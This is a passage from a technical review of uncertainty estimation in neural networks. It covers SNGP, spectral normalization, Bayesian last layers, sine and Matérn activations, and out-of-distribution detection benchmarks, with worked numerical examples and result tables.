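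Wizgall and colleagues addressed this with a regression that accounted for changes in accuracy and depth. For the two Laplace methods, greater improvement in distance preservation was associated with greater improvement in tracking posterior variance, with standardised coefficients of 0.40 and 0.51. After this adjustment, spectral normalization made no detectable difference. Accuracy made a smaller contribution. Among the spectrally normalized networks alone, those that improved more in distance preservation also improved more in uncertainty quality. Neither pattern held for the error-predicting and evidential networks, so something other than distance preservation must explain their gains.

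The result for the last-layer Laplace method is the most relevant to SNGP because both methods compute a variance of the form φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, though φ is the list of hidden features in the Laplace method and a list of random cosines in SNGP. The study therefore makes it plausible that SNGP benefits from preserved distance, but it didn't test SNGP without spectral normalization. It also covers only regression on tabular data, where distance between inputs is more meaningful than pixel distance between images. The evidence is also observational, since the researchers controlled whether a network had spectral normalization but not how well it preserved distance.

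Deeper plain networks preserved distance less well for all eight methods, and spectral normalization generally restored more of it in deeper networks. The networks had at most four residual blocks, so the effect could be larger in deeper image models. The theorem doesn't guarantee the improvement from spectral normalization in these networks, because many of the allowed values of c were above 1, and each block applied ReLU after adding its correction, which can map different inputs to zero even when c is small.

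One test measured how well the uncertainty of models trained on white wines separated red wines from new white ones. Better distance preservation through spectral normalization raised the AUROC of the last-layer Laplace method from 0.933 to 0.982. A plain Mahalanobis distance between the wines' measured properties also scored 0.982, so spectral normalization did no better here than measuring distance directly on the inputs.

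The researchers then selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, and a classifier trained on both colours told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.954. The Laplace method scored 0.424 without spectral normalization and 0.580 with it, SNGP scored 0.547, and ensembles scored 0.666. This result comes from one dataset, with about 134 wines of each colour per run, but it shows that preserving distance doesn't help much when unfamiliar inputs are no further from the training data than familiar ones.

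### Fitting the labels and keeping the distances

A classifier has to shrink differences within a class and stretch differences between classes, while distance awareness requires it to keep differences that the labels don't depend on. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) treated this as a measurable conflict in *ConflictGuide*, a system in which an AI coding agent repeatedly edits a model's training code and keeps the edits that help. For an SNGP model on CIFAR-100, they added two measurements to the agent's feedback: how much closer examples are to their own class's average features than to any other class's, and how uneven the feature geometry is across different pairs of inputs.

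The share of the agent's edits that eased the conflict rose from 10.8% without this feedback to 21.5% with it. In the best of three search rounds, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting house numbers (another ranking score for which 1 is perfect) was 0.813 ± 0.029, compared with 0.789 ± 0.039 for a search guided only by the prediction loss and 0.754 ± 0.032 for the original model. The spreads are large for three seeds, but the loss on familiar images was also lower, at 0.85 compared with 1.18 for the loss-guided search, so prediction and detection can improve together.

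Most of the winning edits changed the random-feature layer, not the constraint on the hidden layers. But one round produced a differentiable form of spectral normalization, combined with orthogonal random features. It scored 0.773 on house numbers, about the same as the 0.771 from the ordinary search.

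## Other networks whose uncertainty grows away from the data

An SNGP layer becomes uncertain far from the data because the mean logit returns to zero there and the variance stays near σ². Other designs leave the logit growing and make the variance grow faster, or build the kernel's behaviour into the hidden units. The mean-field formula puts them on a common scale. With two classes, confidence at distance r depends only on the size of

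z(r) = m(r) / √(1 + πv(r)/8)

where m is the mean logit and v its posterior variance. Suppose that, far out along a ray, m grows like r^p and v like r^q, with q above zero. Then z grows like r^(p − q/2). Confidence tends to 1 if q is less than 2p, to a constant below 1 if q equals 2p, and to 1/2 if q is more than 2p. The logits of a ReLU network grow like r, so the variance has to grow faster than r² to bring the confidence down to an even split.

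| Design | Mean logit m | Variance v | Value of z far away | Confidence far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, dense output layer | ar | 0 | ar | 1 |
| Bayesian last layer on ReLU features | ar | br² | 1.6a/√b | constant below 1 |
| The same with infinitely many extra features | ar | cr³ | 1.6a/√(cr) | 1/2 |
| Exact RBF layer | 0 | σ² | 0 | 1/2 |
| Infinitely wide layer of localised units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
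| Finite layer of sine or cosine units | small random values | at most about σ² | small random values | near 1/2 if the output weights are small |

The factor 1.6 is √(8/π), which comes from the formula when πv/8 is much larger than 1. The limit for the RBF layer also requires the features to keep moving away from the training features as r grows.

The earlier ray example, with a logit gap of 0.3r + 0.2, shows how quickly each model approaches its limit. The table below, calculated for this report, uses v = 0.04r² for the Bayesian last layer and adds 0.01r³ for the extra features. The RBF column has one training point at the origin, with ℓ = 1, σ² = 1, s² = 0.1 and a logit of 0.5 at distance 1.

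| Distance r | No variance | v = 0.04r² | v = 0.04r² + 0.01r³ | Exact RBF layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With quadratic variance, the model's confidence still rises as inputs move away from the data, but it levels off at 0.92. With the cubic term, confidence rises at first and then falls slowly, reaching 0.51 only at a distance of about 14,000.

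### A Bayesian last layer on ReLU features

The second row of the table of limits comes from *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). They keep a trained ReLU network and replace the point estimate of its last-layer weights with a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, usually from a Laplace approximation. In the last linear region along a ray, the features at distance r are approximately ru for some fixed vector u. The logit then has mean r(μ · u) and standard deviation r√(uᵀΣu), so r cancels from their ratio.

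Their theorem bounds the limit for every direction at once:

confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)))

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This is a weak guarantee. With ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ = 0.01, the bound on z is 80, which permits practically complete certainty. The inequality also holds at every input, familiar or not, because |μ · φ| is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ and φᵀΣφ is at least λ‖φ‖² for any feature vector φ. A bound tight enough to prevent overconfidence far away would therefore also limit confidence on the training data (worked out here).

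The experiments show a similar drawback. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks to separate the two most easily confused classes of each dataset, then tested them on uniform noise images multiplied by 100.

| Training data | Confidence on noise, ordinary | Confidence on noise, Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian | Confidence on familiar images, ordinary | Confidence on familiar images, Bayesian |
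|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.675 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.506 | 0.113 | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | 0.988 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.807 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.535 | 0.015 | 0.936 | 0.945 | 0.667 |

Detection went from useless to nearly perfect. The method leaves the decision boundary, and so the accuracy, unchanged, but confidence on familiar images fell by about 20 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling, which fits confidence to held-out labels, gave a confidence of 0.905 on the CIFAR-10 pair, so the Bayesian network's 0.764 was probably too low. The researchers had also chosen the prior variance partly by rewarding uncertainty on uniform noise, and the test images were scaled-up versions of that noise.

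The theorem covers only two classes. In tests with ten or a hundred classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method did very well for CIFAR-10 (mean confidence 0.174, AUROC 1.000) but failed for MNIST (0.999 and 0.096). Kristiadi and colleagues say that all their Bayesian methods performed well in this regime, but the MNIST result contradicts this. The bound is loose enough to allow such a failure. The limit depends on how precisely the data determine the weights along u, so the network could remain highly confident on noise whose features point in the same direction as those of digits. A Laplace approximation over all the layers scored 0.973 on the same test.

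The last-layer method improved detection only slightly on real images, which don't lie thousands of times further out than the training data. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and from 0.788 to 0.804 for those trained on CIFAR-100.

In the same study, Kristiadi and colleagues also tested a Gaussian process as the last layer, trained by deep kernel learning. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC on the scaled noise was 0.985, but its mean confidence there was 0.565, far above the 0.1 that an exact RBF layer would approach. They report that the last-layer Laplace method generally did better, and it had the higher AUROC in 7 of 12 comparisons. The Gaussian process had the higher AUROC in all three MNIST tests, including 0.997 on the noise where the Laplace method failed. It did much worse for CIFAR-100 (0.631 on house numbers, against 0.804 for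 the Laplace method).

### What an ordinary last layer leaves out

Like SNGP, a Bayesian last layer ignores uncertainty about the hidden layers. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) adds some of that uncertainty back. It starts from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in all its weights. Part of this kernel comes from the last layer's features, and the rest from the earlier layers' weights.

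Adding the second part cannot lower the variance. The posterior variance at x\* is the smallest expected squared error of any weighted sum of the noisy observations as a predictor of f(x\*). Adding an independent component to f raises the error of every weighted sum or leaves it unchanged, so the smallest error cannot fall either (worked out here). The 2026 paper proves the corresponding result for its own approximation, whose variance without subsampling is always more conservative than that of a standard last layer.

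A tiny network, calculated for this report, shows how a last layer's variance can fail to reflect distance from the training data. Let f(x) = w(u · x) with two inputs, w = 1 and u = (1, 0), so the only feature is x₁. The only training input is (1, 0), with s² = 0.1. An input at (1, 10) has the same feature, so a standard last layer gives both inputs a variance of 0.09. The full tangent kernel is 2x₁x₁' + x₂x₂', because it also accounts for changes to u, and it gives a variance of 0.10 at the training input and 100 at (1, 10). This kernel can therefore detect an input far from the data even when feature collapse gives that input the same last-layer feature as a training input.

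The published method keeps only part of this advantage. It summarises the earlier layers' contribution as a low-dimensional correction in the last layer's feature space, then fits a Bayesian linear regression to the transformed features. This takes no more computation than a standard last layer. Estimating the correction from a random subset of the training points reduces the computation further, with an error that shrinks as the subset grows. But two inputs with identical last-layer features also have identical transformed features, so the correction can raise the variance of both but can't distinguish between them.

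It doesn't change the growth rate either. In a ReLU network, the output's sensitivity to earlier weights also grows in proportion to r, so the variance remains quadratic. Doubling the variance in the ray example would lower the limiting confidence from 0.92 to 0.84. The paper describes the benefit as better-calibrated uncertainty with the same amount of computation as a standard last layer, which is a more modest aim than an even split between the classes far from the data.

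### Adding infinitely many features

The quadratic growth comes from having a fixed number of ReLU features. Put K features max(0, r − c_j) along a line and give each an independent random weight with variance τ². The variance of their sum is τ² Σ_j (r − c_j)², which is close to Kτ²r² once r has passed all the kinks c_j. If new kinks keep appearing at every distance, with total weight variance τ² per unit length, the sum becomes an integral:

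τ² ∫₀^r (r − c)² dc = τ²r³/3

In their 2021 extension, Kristiadi and colleagues add this cubic variance to a trained Bayesian neural network without changing its mean logits. They use a two-sided version of the kernel, average it over the input's coordinates, and centre and scale the inputs so that the added variance is negligible near the training data. They prove that, for any number of classes C, confidence tends to 1/C far from the training data when predictions use the mean-field formula and a linear approximation of the network in its weights.

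Unlike the variance of an RBF layer, this variance has no upper limit, so it can in principle rank unfamiliar inputs by how far away they are. But it measures distance from the centre of the data rather than from the training points. For the ring of training data described earlier, the added variance must be negligible on the ring and is even smaller at the empty centre (worked out here). The method corrects overconfidence outside the data but relies on the original Bayesian network for uncertainty in gaps within the data.

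Cubic growth is also too slow to matter close to the data, so for their tests on ordinary images Kristiadi and colleagues added the same kind of variance for the hidden-layer representations, with one adjustable scale per layer. They set the scales using either the likelihood of validation labels alone or that likelihood plus a term that rewards uncertainty on smoothed noise images. The table gives the false positive rate (in percent, lower is better) at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over five OOD datasets.

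| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With extra features, validation labels only | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With extra features, labels and noise images | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The gain on MNIST is large with or without the noise images, but nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-10 depends on them. Tuning with noise images made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. Replacing the noise with small ImageNet pictures, which lie closer to the training data, improved detection further but worsened calibration more. According to the paper, this happens because a single scale per layer can't give high variance to unfamiliar inputs and low variance to familiar ones nearby.

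### Sine and cosine units

Another approach changes the activation function. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) studies infinitely wide layers of units √2 sin(wx + b), with random weights w and phases b spread evenly over a full period. Since a sine is a cosine with a shifted phase, these units are random Fourier features, and the distribution of w again determines a shift-invariant, or stationary, kernel. Normal weights give the RBF kernel, and Student-t weights, which have heavier tails, give the rougher Matérn kernels. The table, calculated here for a length-scale of 1, shows the difference.

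| Distribution of the weights | Kernel | Value at distance 0.1 | At 1 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | RBF | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Matérn-3/2 | 0.987 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom (Cauchy) | Exponential | 0.905 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Heavy tails mean that some units oscillate very fast, so even nearby inputs have somewhat different features. In the one-point example, the variance a tenth of a length-scale from the training point is 0.10 with the RBF kernel and 0.26 with the exponential kernel. Meronen and colleagues show that triangle waves and a periodic version of ReLU produce approximately the same kernels as sines.

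SNGP freezes the weights and phases of such a layer, but Meronen and colleagues train them, using the chosen distribution as a penalty. They then approximate the posterior. They found this harder than with ordinary activations. The approximations often misjudged the uncertainty about the phases, so the networks needed relatively many hidden units.

### Stationary everywhere or only near the origin

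An earlier design, by Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, used units that respond only over a limited range. For the Matérn family, the activation jumps or rises at zero and then decays exponentially. Because the phases have a finite spread σ_b, the units cluster around the origin, and the kernel acquires an envelope:

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x‖²/2s_m²) · k_Matérn(x, x') · exp(−‖x'‖²/2s_m²), with s_m² = 2σ_b² + ℓ²

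The prior variance at distance r from the origin is therefore proportional to exp(−r²/s_m²). With σ_b = 2 and ℓ = 1, it falls to 37% of its central value at r = 3 and to about 0.01% at r = 9 (calculated for this report). That far out, every unit's output is nearly zero, so the mean logit is nearly zero and the class probabilities are nearly even. The variance is also nearly zero, because every plausible function under the model is close to zero there. An OOD score based on confidence would flag such an input, while one based on variance would rank it as the most familiar. Periodic units avoid this problem because their outputs don't decay with distance.

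In the 2020 experiments, networks trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were tested on images from all ten. The version with a Matérn-5/2 layer had the same accuracy as the ReLU version, 97%, and a lower average log loss on the known classes, 0.11 against 0.18. Histograms of the variance showed no separation between known and unknown classes for ReLU and some separation for the Matérn layers, with more for rougher kernels. In a simulated radar task with 100 known emitters, the two kinds of network were about equally accurate (59.3% and 59.5%), and the Matérn networks again separated unknown emitters better, though in both experiments the separation was judged by eye.

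The 2021 paper reports AUROC values for a frozen, pretrained image network with a new hidden layer. The score is the variance of the predicted class probabilities, and the familiar images are from CIFAR-10.

| New hidden layer | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.961 | 0.974 |
| RBF, localised units | 0.987 | 0.976 |
| RBF, sine units | 0.988 | 0.942 |
| Matérn-3/2, localised units | 0.983 | 0.973 |
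| Matérn-3/2, sine units | 0.981 | 0.965 |

All four stationary layers beat ReLU on house numbers, but the sine units did no better there than the localised ones and were the weakest on CIFAR-100. Global stationarity helps only where the envelope has decayed, and the features of real images may never lie that far out. CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10, although Meronen and colleagues argue that it isn't strictly OOD because its pictures resemble CIFAR-10's. Users are most likely to meet near-OOD inputs of this kind. The values have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

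As the digits were rotated further, accuracy fell below 0.2, but the stationary models' mean confidence never dropped below about 0.55, which was still better than ReLU. Using the best single estimate of the weights instead of the Laplace approximation gave almost the same curves, so nearly all the reduction in confidence came from the mean logit rather than the variance, as in the cat-and-dog example.

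On tables of numerical data, the choice of activation made little difference. For aerofoil noise prediction, the average log loss fell from 0.51 ± 0.53 with ReLU to 0.05 ± 0.12 with the best periodic RBF layer. On Connect-4 positions, the sine layers had losses of 0.61 to 0.66, slightly worse than ReLU's 0.57.

### Sine networks and disagreement

Hartmut Maennel's 2019 workshop paper, *Uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detection with Sine Networks*, had already used sine units to detect unfamiliar inputs, and *Fourier networks for uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution detection* developed the idea. These networks start with large weights in the first layer, and their uncertainty comes from disagreement within an ensemble instead of a posterior variance.

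A sine layer whose initial weights have standard deviation s starts with a length-scale of 1/s, so large weights make the length-scale short. The leftover logits of a finite layer, a defect in a single network, then help when several networks are averaged, because networks with independently drawn weights have different leftover logits, which tend to cancel. If each network's logit at a distant input is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, one network has a median confidence of 0.97, while the averaged prediction of ten has a median confidence of about 0.59 (calculated for this report). Near the data, all ten fit the same labels and agree.

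ReLU ensembles lack this mechanism because their members can all follow the trend at the edge of the data in the same direction. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald say experiments support using an ensemble's variance as a substitute for uncertainty about the input, but that theory does not yet explain why it works. The argument for sine networks assumes that the members' frequencies still differ after training.

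The short length-scale can also make a network generalise poorly. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2021) trained two-layer networks with sine units and varied only the standard deviation of the first layer's initial weights. The results ranged from very little overfitting to perfect memorisation of the training set. A very short length-scale would produce such memorisation, since each training label would then have little effect on predictions for other inputs. An ensemble of sine networks therefore needs initial weights large enough for its members to disagree about unfamiliar inputs but small enough for them to generalise to familiar ones.

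### What Bayesian inference leaves to the architecture

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even an exact posterior need not recognise unfamiliar inputs, so approximation may not explain the failures above. They consider infinitely wide networks because these are equivalent to Gaussian processes, which allow exact inference for regression. The architecture and the distribution of the weights determine the kernel. The kernel and the training inputs determine the posterior variance, so whether it rises away from the data is settled before training begins.

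The kernel of a wide ReLU layer without constant terms illustrates the problem. For two inputs separated by an angle θ, and scaled so that k(x, x) = ‖x‖², it is

k(x, x') = ‖x‖ ‖x'‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

In an example calculated for this report, with one training point at distance 1 from the origin and s² = 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at the training point. It is 0.009 at an input 0.1 from the origin in a perpendicular direction, and exactly zero at the origin. The variance is therefore ten times lower at an input outside the training set than at the training point, and approximation does not cause this. For images, such a kernel would give a nearly black picture low variance whatever the training set contained.

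One response is to choose the distribution of the weights so that the network behaves like a Gaussian process with a better kernel. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) does this by optimising the match over a chosen range of inputs. It warns that the match is not guaranteed outside that range, where the network may become too confident or too uncertain. To address this, it uses a trainable activation with periodic behaviour, motivated by the 2021 result of Meronen and colleagues.

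D'Angelo and Henning also see a tension between OOD detection and generalisation. A kernel that is good for OOD detection allows functions to take almost any values away from the data, while a kernel that generalises well rules most of those functions out. In the earlier example, the training points are at −1 and +1, and their values equal the inputs. Suppose the true function is a straight line, so that its value at 3 is 3. The model with ℓ = 10 has a squared error of only 1.2 there, but its uncertainty barely rises. The model with ℓ = 1 is much more uncertain there but has a squared error of 8.1. Which model is preferable depends on whether the pattern in the training data continues, and two points aren't enough to tell.

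Consistent with this argument, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) report in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* that Bayesian networks tend to detect OOD inputs less well than non-Bayesian methods, despite their theoretical appeal. They propose a simpler explanation than the kernel, which is that the best non-Bayesian methods train on examples of OOD data, while even recent Bayesian methods had not. The two explanations are compatible, since OOD examples supply information about unfamiliar inputs that neither the prior nor the ordinary training data contains.

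## Tests of whether these models recognise unfamiliar inputs

Tests of SNGP address three claims, and a model can pass the test of one and fail the test of another. The first claim is that its uncertainty rises away from the training data in two-dimensional plots. The second is that it gives out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. The third and strongest is that its predicted probabilities for unfamiliar inputs are accurate.

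### What an OOD benchmark measures

In a typical benchmark, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and give it test images from that dataset mixed with images from another. They compute an uncertainty score for every image and report the AUROC, which measures how well the score separates the two sets. Researchers need to preprocess both sets the same way, since differences in brightness or scale alone could otherwise separate them.

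A detector with a high AUROC can still flag many familiar inputs by mistake. The table shows the share it would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. We calculated these shares for this report, assuming that the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | Familiar inputs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 85% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
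| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.97 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

The AUROC also doesn't measure whether uncertainty rises steadily with distance. If a model gives familiar inputs an uncertainty of 0.1, near OOD inputs 0.9 and far OOD inputs 0.5, its AUROC is 1 on both OOD sets, even though it is less uncertain about the far inputs than the near ones.

The results depend on which datasets researchers choose, and the labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" can be wrong. NINCO, one of the OOD sets that Hofman and colleagues use, was created because older OOD sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. Its creators inspected all 5,879 images individually to exclude such objects. If a fraction c of an OOD set is actually familiar, a detector that correctly labels every image as familiar or unfamiliar has an AUROC of only 1 − c/2 (calculated for this report). This is 0.95 when c = 10%, so small differences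 between good detectors on such a set mean little.

### Uncertainty in two dimensions

Liu and colleagues plotted the models' uncertainty on the two-moons data described earlier and on two nearly flat clusters that a straight line separates, with a third cluster left out of training. They coloured the plane by p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks and a network with dropout were uncertain only near the boundary and were confident on the third cluster. SNGP was uncertain on that cluster, and its map resembled that of an exact Gaussian process.

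This is good evidence that the mechanism works when each input is two numbers and straight-line distance is the right measure. The posterior-risk study described earlier adds supporting measurements on tabular data. We can't tell from either result whether the features of a photograph of an unknown animal will be far from those of the training data.

### The 2022 results

The next table gives the main AUROC results from Liu and colleagues, averaged over 10 seeds. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the largest class probability.

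| Familiar data | OOD data | Plain network | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| CLINC | Out-of-scope requests | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Bacterial DNA | Other bacteria | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

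On images, SNGP's gain over a plain network is larger for far OOD inputs than for near ones. The gains are 0.014 and 0.047 for house numbers, but 0.009 and 0.003 for images from the other CIFAR dataset. The ensemble did better than SNGP on both near-OOD tests. It was also more accurate on CIFAR-100 (82.5% against 80.3%), which may help it with classes that resemble the known ones.

The largest gain is on CLINC, where the model trains on 150 sentences for each of 150 services and has to recognise requests that fit none of them. Under the normal-score assumption used above, SNGP lowers the share of valid requests flagged by mistake from 44% to 16%.

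An ensemble of ten SNGPs had the highest AUROC in five of the six comparisons. The exception was CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where the ensemble scored 0.838 and a single SNGP scored 0.846. That difference is within the spread between seeds.

Augmenting the training data worked about as well as changing the output layer. A plain network trained on CIFAR-10 with AugMix scored 0.958 on house numbers, close to SNGP's 0.960, and 0.923 on CIFAR-100, above SNGP's 0.902. Combining SNGP with AugMix gave 0.976 and 0.925. The two methods therefore complement each other on images far from the training data, such as house numbers, but augmentation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on closer ones, such as CIFAR-100.

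A model can rank inputs well and still be very poorly calibrated, as happened with IsoMax+, another method in the comparison. IsoMax+ trains each image's features to lie close to a learned prototype of its class. On CIFAR-10 it had the best near-OOD result of any single model without augmentation, 0.918, but its ECE was 0.525. Its accuracy was 95.6% and Liu and colleagues describe it as underconfident, so its average confidence must have been only about 0.43 (calculated here). On CIFAR-100 its OOD detection was worse than a plain network's.

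### The choice of score

The largest class probability is only one way to turn a model's output into an uncertainty score. Liu and colleagues found that the Dempster-Shafer score generally detects OOD inputs better, and they report an AUROC of 0.984 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. For K classes with logits z_k, the score is

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(z_k))

This score depends on the overall size of the logits, while the class probabilities depend only on the gaps between them. A ten-class example worked out here shows that the difference matters for ambiguous inputs.

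| Input | Logits | Largest probability | Dempster-Shafer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 8, 8, and eight zeros | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Unfamiliar | 3, and nine zeros | 0.69 | 0.26 |

The familiar input is more uncertain than the unfamiliar one when measured by the largest probability. The Dempster-Shafer score instead rates the unfamiliar input as more uncertain, because the familiar input has strong evidence for two classes, while the unfamiliar one has little evidence for any.

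The score suits an RBF output layer, whose logits all approach zero far from the data. The logits of an ordinary output layer have no such fixed level, since adding the same number to all of them changes the score but not the cross-entropy loss.

On house numbers, the improvement from 0.960 to 0.984 is larger than the improvement from replacing the plain network with SNGP. A fair comparison should therefore use a score that suits each model. Researchers should choose that score before they look at the OOD results, because picking the best one afterwards tunes the detector to the test set.

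### A benchmark of 23 methods

Hofman and colleagues published a much less favourable comparison in November 2026. They introduced a software library and used it to test 23 methods, but did not propose a new detector. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs. The near-OOD images came from NINCO and SSB-hard, a set of 49,000 images from classes easy to confuse with ImageNet's. The far-OOD images showed plants and animals (iNaturalist) or textures. For CIFAR-10, they trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch.

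The AUROC values below are averages over three runs, with spreads of at most 0.014.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Plain network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
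| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

SNGP scored lower than the plain network in all four columns. It was also worse at selective prediction, which withholds a model's predictions on the inputs where it is least confident. Averaged over all rejection rates, accuracy on the remaining ImageNet inputs was 0.892 for SNGP and 0.927 for the plain network.

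The uncertainty score may be part of the explanation. Hofman and colleagues measured SNGP's epistemic uncertainty by drawing 100 sets of logits from its posterior and comparing the resulting probabilities. This comparison can miss a large logit variance. For example, in a two-class model, an OOD input with a mean logit of 6 and a variance of 1 gives sampled probabilities with a standard deviation of only about 0.005, because nearly all of them are close to 1. A familiar borderline input with a mean logit of 0 and a variance of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.08 (both calculated here). The score therefore ranks the familiar input as far more uncertain, although its logit variance is one-tenth as large.

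Two other rows also suggest that the choice of score matters. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble, but computes uncertainty from the range between the lowest and highest probabilities they give each class. This change alone raised the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.024. DDU limits its weights with spectral normalization, as SNGP does, but measures how common an input's features are by fitting a normal distribution to each class. It clearly beat SNGP on both CIFAR-10 tests and on far ImageNet inputs, so networks with this constraint can preserve information that SNGP's score didn't capture. On near ImageNet inputs, DDU did much worse than a plain network, further evidence that distance in feature space is a poor guide to near-OOD inputs.

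SNGP's settings also seem not to have suited every task. In the same benchmark's active-learning tests, models started with a small labelled set and chose which further examples to have labelled. On a dataset of handwritten letters described by numerical features, SNGP's average accuracy was between 0.24 and 0.29. A plain network that chose its examples at random reached 0.93. Guessing among 26 letters would give 0.04, so SNGP had learned only a little. A length-scale too short for the features could cause this kind of failure. Several other methods, including DUQ, failed on this dataset too.

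The image models used the same spectral norm bound (6) and number of features (1,024) as those of Liu and colleagues, but a different length-scale, and the ImageNet network started from weights trained with an ordinary output layer. The benchmark shows that adding SNGP to an existing network with reasonable-looking settings can make OOD detection worse, which matters to anyone who takes the method from a library. Because of the differences in setup, it doesn't prove that a carefully tuned SNGP is worse than a plain network.

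### Corrupted images as OOD inputs

Mucsányi and colleagues compared SNGP with a last-layer Laplace approximation and with a heteroscedastic classifier, which learns to predict a variance for each logit. They tuned hyperparameters separately for each combination of method and output function, and ran each combination five times. They had little reason to favour any of the three methods, because their own proposal, to replace softmax with functions that make the average probability easier to compute, applies to all of them.

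The OOD inputs were corrupted versions of familiar images, mixed with an equal number of clean images. At the mildest corruption level, the best reported AUROC for ImageNet was 0.639, from the Laplace method with sigmoid outputs. Detection improved as corruption became more severe. On CIFAR-10, the best detector was SNGP with sigmoid outputs.

An AUROC near 0.6 isn't necessarily a failure here, because the test measures sensitivity to image quality more than recognition of unfamiliar content. A lightly blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A classifier that handles such images as well as clean ones should be no more uncertain about them, and would therefore score 0.5.

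One variant of SNGP estimates each class's probability from exp(m_k + v_k/2), where m_k is the mean logit and v_k its variance. SNGP gives every class the same variance, so the factor exp(v/2) cancels when the values are normalised, and the probabilities depend only on the mean logits. This variant scored 0.606 on ImageNet, compared with 0.611 for the heteroscedastic classifier and 0.615 for the Laplace method. On this test, most of the ability to detect corruption evidently doesn't come from the posterior variance.

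The output function also changed which method had the lower log loss on familiar images. With a small pretrained vision transformer and softmax outputs, SNGP's log loss on ImageNet was 0.867, worse than the Laplace method's 0.820. When Mucsányi and colleagues instead passed each logit through the normal cumulative distribution function and normalised the results, SNGP had the lower loss, 0.770 against 0.796. Both had an accuracy of about 80.7%. Differences between complete systems may therefore reflect choices like the output function more than the output layer's distance awareness.

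### Whether the stated probabilities are right

A picture of an unknown class has no correct label among the classes the model knows, so we can't check the model's calibration on it in the usual way. We can check it on corrupted images, because their labels stay valid. The table gives the ECE of the models that Liu and colleagues tested (lower is better).

| Test images | Plain network | SNGP | Ensemble of ten |
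|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.107 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

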